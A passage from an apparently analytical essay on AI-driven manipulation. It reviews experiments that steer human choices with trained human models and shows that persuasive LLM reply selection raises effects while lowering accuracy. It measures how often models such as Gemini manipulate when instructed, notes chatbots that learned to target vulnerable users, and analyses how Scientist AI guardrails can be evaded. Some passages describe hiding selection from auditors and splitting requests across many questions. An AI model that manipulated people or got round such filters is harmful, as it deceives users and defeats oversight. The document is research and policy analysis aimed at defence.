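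The adversary first rewarded the target square until a player had settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to moments when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player missed most of them. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success, and the adversary used up one of the other square's rewards just after they had left it. Players always received the outcome assigned to the square they chose, so the adversary steered them without showing them anything false.

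These tactics depended on the right human model. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns from rewards. That adversary got its target choice 73.4% of the time against Q-learning but 58.1% against the model of people.

The second game shows that a planner does not always need information about the individual. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and received no data on how a particular player was responding. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

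In the third game, an investor received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send some of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same human model to train two adversaries to play the partner. They rewarded one for its own earnings and the other for keeping the two players' earnings close.

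The selfish adversary repaid generously at first to gain people's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments. The fair adversary played 155 people and left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the selfish adversary or the random partner. The two adversaries shared a predictor, so their behavior differed because of their rewards. The selfish one also gave up money early to earn more later, which the company's short-sighted program would not do.

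These were short games with small stakes, and the adversary controlled nearly everything that mattered to the player. A platform controls its feed, but viewers also have friends, jobs and other sources of information.

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced the two-square game in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which launched a competition to find the best way of biasing people's choices in it. They estimate that there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible reward schedules, too many to try them all on people. Teams could use mathematical models of choice or qualitative psychological principles. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that the model-based approach was the most successful.

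However, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision making* (2025) reports that an algorithm based on the qualitative idea that people are attracted to patterns outperformed all other contenders. The algorithm gave one option rewards that followed an easily tracked pattern, and people came to prefer that option two to one, even though this left them slightly worse off. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the competing teams, explains that the competition had separate tracks for schedules fixed in advance and schedules that adapted to each participant, which may be why both papers could report a win. In a game this simple, one good insight about people can apparently compete with a model of their choices, though a trained model is useful to a manipulator who has no such insight.

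### Explanations written to produce a decision

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) used the same approach to influence people taking advice from an AI system. Participants saw a case, the system's recommendation, and an explanation that showed how much each feature of the case had supposedly counted for or against the recommendation. The four tasks were to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic.

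Li and Yin first collected 15 decisions from each of 272 people. For each task, they trained a small network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. These models were right 65% to 79% of the time, which is modest for a choice between two answers.

Li and Yin then used the models to write new explanations. For each case, they picked a target decision, started from random feature weights, and adjusted the weights until the model predicted that people would make that decision. The recommendation stayed the same, and the new weights had to add up in its favour. They did not need access to the system that made the recommendation.

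In the first round, the targets were discriminatory judgments, such as that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Between 65 and 92 people per task saw the altered explanations, while others saw explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. The altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. In the toxicity task, the difference was only marginally significant.

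In the second round, Li and Yin changed the targets to the answers most likely to be correct, according to a method that combines people's independent judgements with the system's. The same human models and procedure made people's decisions more accurate in three of the four tasks. The exception was again toxicity, where people who saw the standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

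Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice anything wrong. The ratings support this, but they measure suspicion only indirectly, and a small difference could go undetected with groups of this size.

By Susser and colleagues' account, the helpful explanations were as manipulative as the discriminatory ones. In both rounds, people believed they were reading the system's reasons, but they were reading numbers chosen to influence their decisions. Changing the planner's goal from harmful to beneficial improved those decisions, but the influence remained hidden.

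### Learning to steer from honest advice

A planner can also steer someone by distorting the prediction itself. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) shows when an adviser can fully control a person's decision through recommendations alone.

In the paper's main example, a loan manager receives an algorithm's estimate of how likely an applicant is to repay. Like many people, he discounts high probabilities, and he acts on the square root of the odds he hears. If an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying (odds of 4 to 1), an honest estimate leads him to act on odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If the algorithm falsely reports 94% (about 16 to 1), he acts on the true odds of 4 to 1 and makes the right decision.

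More generally, if n is the recommendation and y is the probability the person acts on, Xu and Dean's example has the form

y / (1 − y) = δ · (n / (1 − n))^γ.

Here γ measures how strongly the person responds to changes in the recommendation, and δ measures how much they favour or disfavour applicants of a given kind. The algorithm has full control if, for every case, some recommendation produces the target decision. Anyone who follows this formula is fully controllable, because moving n from 0 to 1 moves y through every value in between. If the target is 80%, someone who never goes above 60% for a certain group, whatever the algorithm recommends, is not controllable.

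The algorithm has to learn γ and δ, and Xu and Dean prove that it can do so from a record of entirely truthful advice. Suppose two applicants look the same to the manager, but the algorithm rated one at 50% and the other at 80%. If he treated these ratings as 50% and 67%, the algorithm can work out that γ is 0.5 and δ is 1. A company could therefore give its staff honest recommendations for a year, then use the records to learn how to distort the next year's recommendations. A Scientist AI predictor could remain honest throughout, still reporting 80% while the scaffold showed the manager 94%.

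In their theoretical analysis, Xu and Dean assume that people's decisions contain no random variation, that the algorithm knows the ideal decision, and that the person has no private information. They present the results as limits on what is possible under the best conditions, so real advisers should have less control.

### People who know that someone is steering them

People can respond differently once they realise what the adviser is doing. Xu and Dean study this by considering a manager who understands probabilities perfectly but wants to be more lenient than the algorithm is.

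Suppose the manager wants to double every applicant's odds of repayment, and an applicant's true chance is 50%. If the algorithm reports this accurately, he acts on 67%. The algorithm learns this and reports 33%, which he turns into 50%. When he realises the reports are too low, he starts multiplying the odds by four, which brings him back to 67%. The algorithm responds by reporting 20%, then 11%, and so on. Eventually the reports fall close to zero for almost everybody, and he learns almost nothing from them.

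Xu and Dean also analyse what happens if the algorithm and the manager anticipate each other. In equilibrium, the algorithm reveals only a range that contains the true value. If it gave a different recommendation for every true value, the manager could work out the truth and then do as he liked. So a person who understands the adviser's method can escape full control, but gets vaguer advice as a result.

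Few people know that much about the systems that advise them, but some general knowledge may still help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played a language model in training and then met persuasive AI agents in several scenarios. The exercise made them less susceptible to persuasion overall, but it did not simply make them refuse everything. In a charity scenario, participants who had done the exercise and agreed to give donated more than donors in the control group. In a hotel-booking scenario, participants who had done the exercise rated the agent as more ethical and more persuasive.

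A human model trained on people before they did the exercise would probably mispredict how they behave afterwards. The operator could collect new records and retrain it, much as the algorithm in Xu and Dean's example learns the manager's new rule. How long resistance lasts would then depend partly on whether people learn faster than the operator.

### Testing messages before sending them

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran almost exactly the company's program on real people. British adults discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a statement about the issue before and after. The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much people's beliefs would change. They call this copy a reward model, but here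 it only made forecasts. At each turn, the chat model wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in a later study, and a program sent the one with the largest predicted change.

This selection made two open models from Meta 2.32 percentage points more persuasive on average. The effect of the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the effect of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model. An operator with limited computing power could therefore gain a lot from a good forecaster and a simple rule for choosing replies.

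The gain was much smaller for commercial models, at 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which means a smaller σ in the selection formula. All the candidates in a conversation also followed the same persuasion strategy, and the researchers expect that choosing across strategies would work better. Adding more candidates would help less, because going from 12 to 20 raises mₙ only from about 1.6 to 1.9.

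Selection also reduced the share of accurate claims in the open models' replies by 2.22 percentage points. The program ranked replies only by predicted belief change, so inaccuracy did not lower a persuasive reply's rank. An operator who wanted accurate replies would have to add accuracy to the choice rule.

The reward model learned from real people's responses. An operator without such records might test messages on simulated people instead, which is cheaper but riskier. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) compared how real people and two kinds of simulated participants responded to messages encouraging environmentally friendly behaviour. Real people's average score on the consumption measure rose by 0.0165, while the simulated participants' scores rose by 0.1387 and 0.2463, about 8 and 15 times as much.

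The paper attributes part of the difference to social desirability, the tendency to give answers that sound good. Unlike exaggeration alone, this tendency could spoil a planner's ranking of the messages. Simulated people might respond most to messages with a strong moral appeal even if real people did not, and the operator would then choose the message that best prompts simulated people to sound virtuous.

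Conversations are harder to test in advance, because each reply depends on what the person has come to believe. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulator that keeps an explicit record of a simulated person's beliefs. It breaks each persuasive message into separate claims, updates those beliefs according to the rules of probability, and then writes the person's next reply. A planner could use such a simulator to try out whole conversations before sending the first message.

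The paper also reports experiments with 171 people, in which language models changed opinions more than control conversations did, in both text and speech. Some groups were small, with 32 people in the standard text version and 24 in the spoken one. The results show that the persuaders had an effect, but not whether simulated beliefs change in the same way as real ones. A planner would need that answer before relying on the simulator.

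### When more search makes things worse

The highest forecast in a long list is often high partly because a forecasting error raised it. Suppose each of the company's forecasts equals the true renewal rate plus an independent random error, large enough to reduce the correlation between forecasts and true rates to 0.5. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of 4 points, twice that of the true rates. Among 100 messages, the one with the highest forecast has an expected forecast of 20% but an expected true rate of only 12.5%. With 10,000 messages, the forecast rises to about 25% and the true rate to 13.9%, so the gap between them widens as the company searches more messages.

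A forecaster close to the ideal Bayesian posterior would correct for this by keeping its forecasts closer to the average, because its evidence about each message was weak. It would forecast about 12.5% for the winning message. The company would then know what to expect, but would still fall short of the 15% possible with a perfect forecaster.

In this example, searching harder still improves the true result a little, but with a different kind of error it can make the result much worse. Suppose the forecaster predicts a 40% renewal rate for one message in a thousand when the true rate is 2%. Such a message will have a higher predicted rate than practically every ordinary one. A list of 100 messages has about a 10% chance of containing one, so the expected true rate falls from 12.5% to about 11.5%. A list of 10,000 almost certainly contains one, and the program will send it and get a 2% renewal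 rate.

Dezfouli and colleagues call this problem extrapolation error. Their human model learned from people who played under ordinary conditions, but the adversary could push the game into situations that no player had faced. The model's predictions would be poor there, and the adversary might learn to exploit a weakness that only the model had. The researchers used very small networks to reduce this risk. Such errors may partly explain the drop from 76.4% in simulation to 70% with people, although the researchers also note that the two groups of players may have differed.

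An operator can catch many of these mistakes by testing the chosen messages on new data. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) recommends that researchers who simulate survey participants split their human data in two, using one half to choose the best simulation setup and the other to see how well that setup performs. The company could similarly send each of its ten best messages to a thousand viewers and keep the one that worked. Dezfouli and colleagues propose also retraining the human model on the results and repeating the whole process.

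Trials on real people make the company's plan more reliable but also easier to discover. Ten thousand viewers would receive messages that have not been tested on people, and some viewers may complain. A planner that relies entirely on predictions sends viewers nothing to complain about until the final message.

### Where the candidate messages come from

The program can only choose from the messages on its list. Listing the options was easy in Dezfouli and colleagues' games, because the adversary had a handful of permitted moves at each step. In a conversation, the possible messages are practically endless and most are useless. Somebody has to write a list worth searching, so the company seems to have some need for a system that can persuade.

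The predictor can also write the list of candidate messages if it can reproduce a language model's next-word probabilities, as Bengio and colleagues expect of Scientist AI. The company's program could describe a situation in which a skilled salesperson is writing to this viewer, then ask the predictor how likely each possible next word is. Every answer would be an honest forecast of what a salesperson would write. The program would pick a word at random according to those probabilities and repeat until it had a whole message. Running this a hundred times would produce a hundred candidates.

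Starting with better messages can raise renewals as much as searching through many ordinary ones. If messages in the style of a skilled salesperson averaged 12% renewals instead of 10%, the improvement would match what the 0.5 forecaster gains by choosing among nearly 30 ordinary messages instead of sending one at random. Asking for several kinds of persuader, such as a salesperson, a friend and a doctor, would also make the messages more varied, which would increase σ.

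The program can also do part of the selection in its query, by requesting a prediction of what the salesperson wrote given that the viewer then renewed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each message is then proportional to how likely the salesperson was to write it multiplied by how likely it was to succeed. With the original figures of 10% and 2 points, and a perfect predictor, the resulting message has an expected renewal rate of 10.4%. If the query specifies that ten similar viewers all received the message and all renewed independently, the expected rate rises to about 13.1%, the same as when a perfect forecaster picks the best of ten messages.

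The wording of such a question matters because a message can be common among successful messages without having caused any success. For example, companies often write "thank you for staying with us" to customers who have already decided to renew. The program would have to specify that the salesperson picked the message without knowing what the viewer had decided. If it did so correctly, an auditor who searched the company's code for a step that compares messages would not find one, because the predictor would make the comparison in producing its answer.

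## What happens when a language model is given the goal of persuading

The company's renewal program needed a forecaster, a list of messages and a rule for choosing among them. An operator who uses a language model can replace most of this with one instruction, such as "persuade this customer to renew". The model then writes a message, reads the reply and writes another. Researchers have tested models given such instructions on tens of thousands of people, and in most trials they put the goal in the prompt.

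The trials therefore measure capability. Changing people's minds when told to shows what an operator could do with a model, but shows little about whether the model would try to influence anyone unasked. Evidence of such a motive would have to come from influence that nobody requested, such as the harmful encouragement that Williams and colleagues' models learned from user ratings. Weak results are also ambiguous, since a model may fail to persuade people because it can't or because its training discourages it from trying.

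### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The reply-selection experiment described earlier was part of this study. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, and the prompt gave the model one of eight persuasion strategies. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in average final opinion, on a 100-point scale, between people who had these conversations and people who had no persuasive conversation.

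Talking with GPT-4o moved people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added only about 1.6 points on average. Among models that companies had trained further before release, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers treat as equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A developer could therefore make its next model much more persuasive without making it larger, possibly unintentionally.

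Personal information helped very little. The researchers gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included nine demographic and political details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. For political arguments, knowing what persuades people in general seems to help far more than knowing about the individual. However, the models had much less information about each person than a video platform has in years of viewing records, so such records might still help.

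Training the open models further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations didn't help much either. It raised persuasiveness by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The same models gained far more when a program chose their replies by how persuasive it predicted they would be.

The most effective strategy was to give people a lot of information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some strategies from political psychology did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

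Many of the additional claims were false. Across the study, an automated checker, which the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% under the information strategy and 78% under the others. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

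Falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Debaters and canvassers against language models

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people who had strong reasons to do well. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all prompted to use the information strategy, raised agreement by about 13 points relative to a control group that chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

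| Human persuaders | Preparation | Rise in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

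The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. All the persuaders except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000. When the researchers estimated each person's persuasive effect separately in the first two experiments, nobody's exceeded the AI average.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. They practised against the AI system that had beaten them, saw how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI system would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by about one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

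The models normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models no longer did better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

The AI systems' advantage in these trials seems to have come mostly from how fast they could write, not from a better model of people. When slowed to human speed, they showed no sign of understanding their audience better than a good debater does. But slowing them also made people find them more human and feel less understood by them, so the comparison doesn't prove that the number of claims explained the advantage, although that number also predicted persuasiveness across the human groups.

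Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add some weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular person finds convincing, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with honest persuasion, but the third would be closer to manipulation, because a persuader could exploit it with irrelevant or false claims. The data do not show which explanation is right.

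People also had trouble noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and people with more time to check each claim might do better.

### Opinions, actions and preferences

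A person's agreement with a policy can change while her underlying preferences stay the same. She may come to support a tax on sugary drinks because she now believes that it prevents diabetes, which she already cared about. Her preferences would change if she instead came to care less about the freedom to buy what she likes. Hackenburg and colleagues' measures do not distinguish these cases, so neither study shows that a model changed what people fundamentally want.

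The fourth experiment in 2026 measured an action, donating to charity. It compared 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model was prompted to give concrete information about what donations achieve. After the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the model increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The money was real, but giving away a £1 survey bonus is easier than committing to a monthly donation.

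An AI that changes people's opinions doesn't necessarily change their actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AI's effects on the two could be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action. Li and Ji found a similar gap between opinions and actions in their climate experiment.

Most of the change in opinion also wore off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again that September, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had taken part got another £1 to divide, and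 neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Temporary effects are enough for an operator who wants a vote tomorrow or a purchase today. The video platform needs a lasting change in taste, which one conversation seems unlikely to produce. But it reaches the same people every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

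### Scoring tendency and success separately

Akbulut and colleagues, whose Google DeepMind study tested Gemini 3 Pro, measured how often the model used manipulative means as well as how far it changed people. They ran nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants in each experiment fell into three groups:

- One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting a certain investment fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
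- Another talked with a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The control group read cards that argued for one side, without talking to a model.

Another language model checked each reply for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The tendency score was the share of replies that contained at least one cue. Only the policy conversations were scored this way, and their score was 30.3% with the instruction to manipulate and 8.8% without it.

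The 8.8% figure is closer to a natural tendency than the 30.3% figure, but the experimenters still told the model what to promote. It measures how often the model chose manipulative means for a goal it was given, not how often it would adopt such a goal by itself. The eight cues also don't cover every kind of manipulation. A reply full of invented statistics could contain none of them, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that people would struggle to detect the false statistics.

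Akbulut and colleagues measured success by comparing each AI group with the card readers on four outcomes. The two belief outcomes were whether people who already leaned towards the promoted side moved further that way, and whether people who opposed it switched sides. The two action outcomes were whether people made a commitment in principle, such as agreeing to sign a petition, and whether they risked or gave up some of their bonus. Participants learned only afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

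On policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs and won petition signatures more often than the cards did. The two versions did not differ significantly, although one used manipulative cues more than three times as often. Neither had a significant effect on donations. In finance, both versions led more people to switch sides and more to invest their bonus, again with no significant difference between versions. The manipulative version was better at strengthening existing beliefs.

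Results differed in health, where the manipulative version made more people switch supplements than either the other version or the cards did. The version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views, perhaps because participants found the model repetitive and less helpful on health. Neither version significantly affected what people did. A rating of two supplements is closer to a measure of preference than agreement with a policy is, but the rating may still reflect new beliefs about which supplement works.

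A higher tendency to manipulate sometimes went with greater success, but did not reliably predict it. Results also varied by cue. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model maligned other groups or encouraged doubt about the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

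A model's score for its tendency to manipulate in one setting may also be a poor predictor of its tendency in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* ranked six models by how often they manipulated in 13,590 scenarios across six environments. The average rank correlation between environments was 0.055, so the ranking in one environment barely helped predict the ranking in another. Instructions and incentives had the largest influence where models could gain by misrepresenting what they were going to do, while task difficulty mattered most where they could gain by misrepresenting a fact.

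*CogManip* (2026) used an AI judge to rate 13 models on 15 manipulative strategies across 1,000 scenarios. The four models with the highest total scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2, also ranked near the top for general ability. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest ability rating of the models compared but was not among these four. More capable models may tend to manipulate more, but this exception suggests that the connection isn't inevitable.

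### What a capable model with a low tendency shows

Suppose a model attempts manipulation in 1% of conversations and one attempt in ten succeeds. In ten million conversations, it will manipulate about 10,000 people. If an operator's instructions raise the rate of attempts to 30% and the success rate stays the same, that number becomes 300,000. The instructions have increased the model's tendency to manipulate but not its capability.

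A low tendency to manipulate is good evidence about how a model treats people under test conditions. If those conditions resemble ordinary use, most users are at less risk from the model itself. The evidence doesn't extend to other operator prompts, as the difference between 8.8% and 30.3% shows. An average can also be low even when a few people are seriously harmed, such as the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

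A model that uses few manipulative cues can still have considerable influence. In the policy experiments, the model without manipulative instructions changed about as many minds as the one with them. Participants did not know that this model had a goal. Whether its influence is a problem depends on how accurate its arguments are and who chose the goal.

A predictor such as Scientist AI may have no tendency to manipulate, so a useful test would measure how much influence a planner gained by using its answers. Akbulut and colleagues explicitly exclude the use of models as tools for producing manipulative material in other influence campaigns, so their method would need to be extended to measure this.

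### How developers set thresholds

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. In the April 2026 version, the latest the company lists, a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The manipulation must also be reasonably likely to add to expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company labels the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

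Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), evaluations first compare a model with an alert threshold that the company sets slightly below this critical level. If the model reaches the critical level, the company has to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept that argument before the company releases the model outside Google. The body may consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

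The April revision also recommended stronger security for models that reach the manipulation level, to prevent theft by insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind argues against more expensive security because harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. AI's persuasive effects weaken over several months, which gives this argument some support. The argument is less convincing for elections, where a temporary change of opinion can have a permanent result.

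The framework classifies manipulation as misuse, in which a person exploits the model. A threshold based on capability fits this case because that person can supply the goal. Its risk factors for misuse include the strength of safeguards, the scale of release and past incidents. It lists the model's own tendencies as a factor only in its separate section on AI research and misalignment. That section has a level for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control, but the definition does not mention manipulating people. A model that manipulated its own developers could therefore pose a danger that the manipulation threshold was not designed to detect.

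Google DeepMind measures both a model's success at manipulation and its tendency to manipulate, which it says helps it design more targeted safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2026). Akbulut and colleagues' experiments expand on the tests the company reported for Gemini 3 Pro. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the April revision of the framework an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

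OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked in its *Preparedness Framework*. The first version listed it as one of four categories, each graded from low to critical. Version 2, published in April 2025, tracks only the other three. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models for this risk before releasing them. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, along with restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying and investigations of misuse.

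The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had also left persuasion off its list of research categories, which covers possible severe risks that the company is still studying. OpenAI's approach addresses the model's tendency to manipulate and the customer's conduct, but no longer requires measuring capability before release. Rules against manipulation may work well if customers follow them and models behave as intended, but OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target and does not claim that its models already meet it perfectly. Without a capability test, it is also harder to judge how much damage a customer could do before an investigation caught them.

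Both companies' safeguards apply mainly to their own models. An operator could use a forecaster and a selection rule, as in the 2025 study, to make a small open model more persuasive. If the operator ran that model on its own computers, neither company would see the conversations.

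## Limiting what a predictor may be asked and what it may answer

A developer can refuse certain questions and withhold certain answers if people can only reach a predictor through a service that the developer runs. The developer has little control over a model that operators run on their own computers. It can also try to build a predictor that contains little information about people.

### Questions about people that look like questions about the world

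Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse Scientist AI and say that access to it will need to be restricted and regulated. They are optimistic that two constraints may be enough for a public interface. Users could ask questions only in "fact mode", the form that contextualization reserves for statements about the world, and they could not ask how agents behave. For example, they could not ask what an expert chemist in their position would do to make LSD. A second copy of the system would filter out such questions and any others whose answers were likely to cause significant harm.

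Fact mode would stop the video company's renewal program from drafting messages by asking the predictor which word a skilled salesperson would write next, because that is a question about what somebody says. But the company could get its drafts from an ordinary language model and ask the predictor only whether the viewer renews if sent a given draft. Fact mode would allow that question, because "she renews" is a statement about the world. Only the ban on questions about agents would block it.

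That ban is hard to apply because so much of what happens in the world depends on what people do. One of the useful questions Fornasiere and colleagues list for their system is whether a policy will decrease carbon emissions. The answer depends on how drivers, households and firms respond. A strict filter would block the question, while a filter that only checked for references to people would allow it, along with most of what a manipulator wants to know. Forecasts about sales, elections and public health raise the same problem.

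| Question phrased as a fact | Honest use | Manipulative use |
|---|---|---|
| Will this cereal sell 10,000 boxes next week if the packet says "last chance to buy"? | A shop decides how many boxes to order | The maker picks the false deadline that sells most |
| Will turnout in this district fall below 50% if voters receive this letter? | Officials check that a letter about voting rules isn't confusing | A campaign picks the letter that keeps its opponents at home |
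| Will vaccinations rise by 5% if clinics send this reminder? | A health agency picks a clear reminder | A group opposed to vaccines learns which wording puts people off |

The interface could answer questions about totals and refuse questions about individuals. The chatbots trained on user ratings learned to pick out vulnerable people, and this restriction would make that harder. It would do much less to protect an electorate. In the large British persuasion study, personal information added less than one point to a model's effect on political opinions, so a campaign would lose little by asking only about whole districts.

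Another option is to allow forecasts of what will happen but refuse interventional questions, which ask what would happen if someone took a given action. A shop could still ask about next week's demand, and election officials could still ask how many voters to expect. This rule targets steering more precisely, but public health would lose most from it, because health agencies mainly want to know which measure would work. The rule would also block the question about carbon policy. If the developer exempted health agencies, the rule would depend on who was asking as well as what they asked.

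Each of these rules also has to work when users replace a question about people with one about a quantity that depends on people. The filter therefore has to check what the answer depends on, however the question is worded. The optimism of Fornasiere and colleagues is easier to share in the LSD case than in the case of influence. The chemistry of LSD can be separated from the chemist, and a filter for dangerous chemistry could catch the reworded question, whereas the useful fact in the case of influence is itself about people.

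### The guardrail's rule

The guardrail looks at the consequences of an answer, so it does not need to sort questions by subject. Suppose a user asks a question and the predictor's answer is the probability q. Before releasing q, the scaffold asks the predictor how likely a designated harmful event, H, would be if the system released q, and how likely it would be if the system returned "no prediction". Bengio and colleagues define the increase in risk as

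Δ = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, stay silent).

Q is the predictor's probability and c is the context available to the scaffold. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The scaffold withholds the answer if Δ is at least the threshold α. Both terms are interventional predictions, which compare two things the system could do with this query while its rule for every other query stays the same.

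In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to a designated harm. If the chance of that harm were 1% without an answer, Δ (the increase in log-odds from answering) would be about 3.75, and the scaffold would withhold the answer under any reasonable threshold.

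A threshold in log-odds allows a larger absolute increase in risk for common harms than for rare ones. With α at 0.1, an answer can multiply the odds of H by up to about 1.1, which would raise a risk of 0.1% to 0.11% but a risk of 30% to about 32%. Two percentage points is a large increase if H affects ordinary customers, and manipulation is more likely than a toxin attack to be a common harm of this kind.

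The rule also relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. If a health agency asks whether hospitals will run out of beds, withholding the forecast could itself lead to deaths. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

Withholding a forecast can also reveal information. If the scaffold withheld forecasts only for the most manipulative messages, the company could identify those messages by seeing which forecasts were missing. The developer could avoid this by deciding whether to answer based on the question alone and refusing a whole set of comparisons at once, but this would also withhold many harmless answers.

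### A hundred acceptable answers

Suppose α is 0.1 and H has a 0.1% chance of happening if the system never answers. A user asks 100 questions, and releasing each answer adds 0.05 to the log-odds of H, so every answer passes. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and brings the risk to about 13%. After another 100 such answers, the risk would be about 96%.

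The effects may not simply add up. The hundredth forecast about very similar messages may tell the user almost nothing new. But several forecasts can also be more useful together than separately, because a company with only one has nothing to compare it with. The renewal program works by comparing forecasts, so a rule that examines one answer at a time is badly suited to stopping it.

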